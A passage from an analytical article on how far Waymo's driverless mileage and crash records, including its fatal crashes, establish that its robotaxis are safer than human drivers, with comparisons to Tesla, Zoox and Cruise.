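Critics also argue that the comparison makes Waymo look safer than it is because robotaxis often drive with nobody inside to get hurt. About half of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study involved empty cars, and 81% of these caused no injury, compared with 55% of crashes involving occupied cars. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injuries. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference.

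Another objection is that Waymo's new cars with expensive sensors are compared with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Some critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) think the results mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. The age of the cars seems to matter little. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than human-driven models from 2018 to 2021.

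The new UN rules call for a comparison with a competent driver, not the average one. Crash records can't provide this comparison because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. A driverless car could be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. A reduction in crashes of 80% or more makes this less likely, but how much less depends on careful drivers' share of crashes.

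### Deaths

Deaths are still too rare to support a firm conclusion. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would die in 271.3 million miles. Even if no one had died, the distance would have fallen just short of the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed for 95% confidence.

That national rate counts people killed, whereas the robotaxi data count cars involved. If two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death but two cars in a fatal crash. In the IIHS data, which allow a closer match, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in the 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes.

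Waymo vehicles were in two such crashes. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* places the first in San Francisco in January 2025. According to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, the Waymo was empty and standing in traffic when a human driver hit it from behind.

The second happened in Tempe in September 2025. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the federal report, describes a Waymo slowing to turn into a parking lot while a pedestrian crossed the entrance. According to *Data*, a newspaper article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, a motorcyclist ran into the back of the Waymo and fell, and another car then hit him and drove away. The motorcyclist died, and the federal report lists this as a fatal crash for Waymo. The company counts the worst injury in the whole sequence of events, so this crash should also be among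 its three serious ones.

The June figures don't include a third death, which happened in August 2026 in Dallas, outside the five cities they cover. In CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, police say that an SUV hit a man who had walked into the road, and that he fell into the other lane, where a Waymo hit him. Waymo says its car had detected him and slowed to about 5 mph, and that he struck its left rear.

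Westword reports that Waymo was not considered at fault in any of the three crashes. Removing them from Waymo's total would still bias the comparison, because the human figures also include drivers whom somebody else hit.

A fleet that had fatal crashes at the human rate would be expected to have six, and would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo's record therefore narrowly misses the 95% standard. It would meet the standard at about 286 million miles without another fatal crash, or at about 350 million with one more. In June, Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, so either distance was only months away.

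Waymo does not yet claim a result on deaths. Instead, it cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about how the car reacts, but its strength depends on how closely the simulated conditions match real ones.

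### Changing software and missing conditions

A company can build a record like this only after it has put its cars on the road. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and drove 74,000 driverless miles there that year. Human drivers would average less than 0.01 serious crashes over that distance. Nobody could have used so few miles to tell an excellent car from a bad one, so Waymo had to base its decision to release the cars on other evidence.

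Waymo also holds that a lower crash rate is a benefit but does not establish what level of safety is reasonable. The company makes that judgment before release, using a safety case and a set of approval criteria, and afterwards checks it against the crash figures. Teoh and colleagues agree that a crash rate below that of human drivers does not by itself make a robotaxi service safe.

The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. The changes therefore seem to have helped on average so far, but the next version could still be worse.

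A large fleet can check a new version fairly quickly. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo drives about 17 million miles in a month. Human drivers would have about 65 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo normally has about 12, so a version that was no better than human drivers would soon stand out. Serious crashes are less informative because human drivers would have only between three and four in the same month. A new version would meet the 95% standard only if it had none, and then only barely. A fault like the one with school buses would not show up in either count, because it caused no collisions.

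The comparison also leaves out some difficult conditions. None of the five cities gets much snow. Waymo plans to open its service in snowy Denver before the end of 2026, and the existing record will provide little evidence about how it will perform in its first winter there. Waymo's comparison charts omit cities where it has driven too few miles.

The crash figures also exclude freeways, because Waymo had driven few miles on them. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving therefore does not contradict the figures, even though the state called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News. Koopman, quoted by Infobae, warns that such overall figures can serve as publicity and make unusual failures look unimportant.

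### What the record implies about perception

The mileage supports claim (c), that the system has fewer accidents than human drivers, for Waymo's cars on ordinary streets in five cities. It also supports a form of claim (b), a bound on the failure rate. At 95% confidence, the cars have a serious crash less than once in 35 million miles, as long as the software and the driving conditions stay as they were. The mileage does not support claim (d), because few if any people tried to fool the cars. The cars' known mistakes rule out claim (a).

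All these results concern the whole system, but they also put an upper limit on how often perception errors lead to crashes, because the total includes those crashes. The cars had seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, so the true rate is below one in about 20 million miles at 95% confidence. Perception errors that lead to such a crash are at least that rare, and no collection of test images has provided comparable evidence.

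The record does not show how often the camera network misses a pedestrian. Suppose the network misses one for a dangerously long time once every 20,000 miles, and the radar or laser sensor detects the person in 999 of every 1,000 such cases. The car would then hit a pedestrian once every 20 million miles. A car with the same network but only cameras would hit one every 20,000 miles. Waymo's remote staff may also prevent some accidents by advising cars that cannot clearly identify what they have detected.

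A perception system can also detect an obstacle that isn't there, which may cause the car to brake without reason. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved an injury or a deployed airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers, and when the Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always too cautious. In one case, the Waymo had stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

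If Waymo's cars often stopped suddenly, other cars should rear-end them more often than they rear-end human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that this happened 40% less often, although with only 13 such crashes, the true rates could be about the same. Waymo's cars rear-ended the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. The system therefore does not seem to avoid collisions by braking so readily that it gets hit from behind more often.

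### Tesla and other operators

Other companies' records support much weaker conclusions, mainly because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The IIHS researchers counted crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, and found 50 by Cruise, 10 by Zoox and 10 by smaller operators. These totals include crashes during drives with a human supervisor. Ten crashes would be a good record for Zoox over 50 million miles and a terrible one over 500,000, but outsiders do not know which figure is closer to its actual mileage.

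Tesla and Zoox both say their technology is safer than human drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times. Tesla's driverless Cybercab is too new to have much of a safety record. US regulators opened an investigation into the Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin.

Most Teslas that drive themselves have a person at the wheel who must be ready to take over, so a low crash rate in these cars is evidence about the software and the driver together. If the software made a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and drivers corrected 99 out of 100, the cars would crash only once every million miles. Without a driver, the same software would crash a hundred times as often. Supervised driving can also be less safe than a good driver alone, because people who watch an automated system for a long time tend to lose attention or trust it too much, as IIHS notes.

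Crashes of supervised cars are hard to interpret for the same reason. On 22 October 2026, a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old man who had walked onto a freeway in Vallejo, California, at about 2:35 a.m. The driver told police the car was driving itself. The Los Angeles Times article *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026) reports that video shows the car traveling at about 70 mph, then braking and swerving before it hit him. The article does not establish when the cameras first detected the man or whether an attentive human driver could have stopped in time.

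Comparing the companies properly would require the same data from all of them. Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators make every operator report its mileage by month and place, and whether a human was supervising the car. They also want crash reports to use the injury categories police already use for human drivers. Researchers could then calculate crash rates without reading hundreds of crash descriptions, which will become impractical as the fleets grow.
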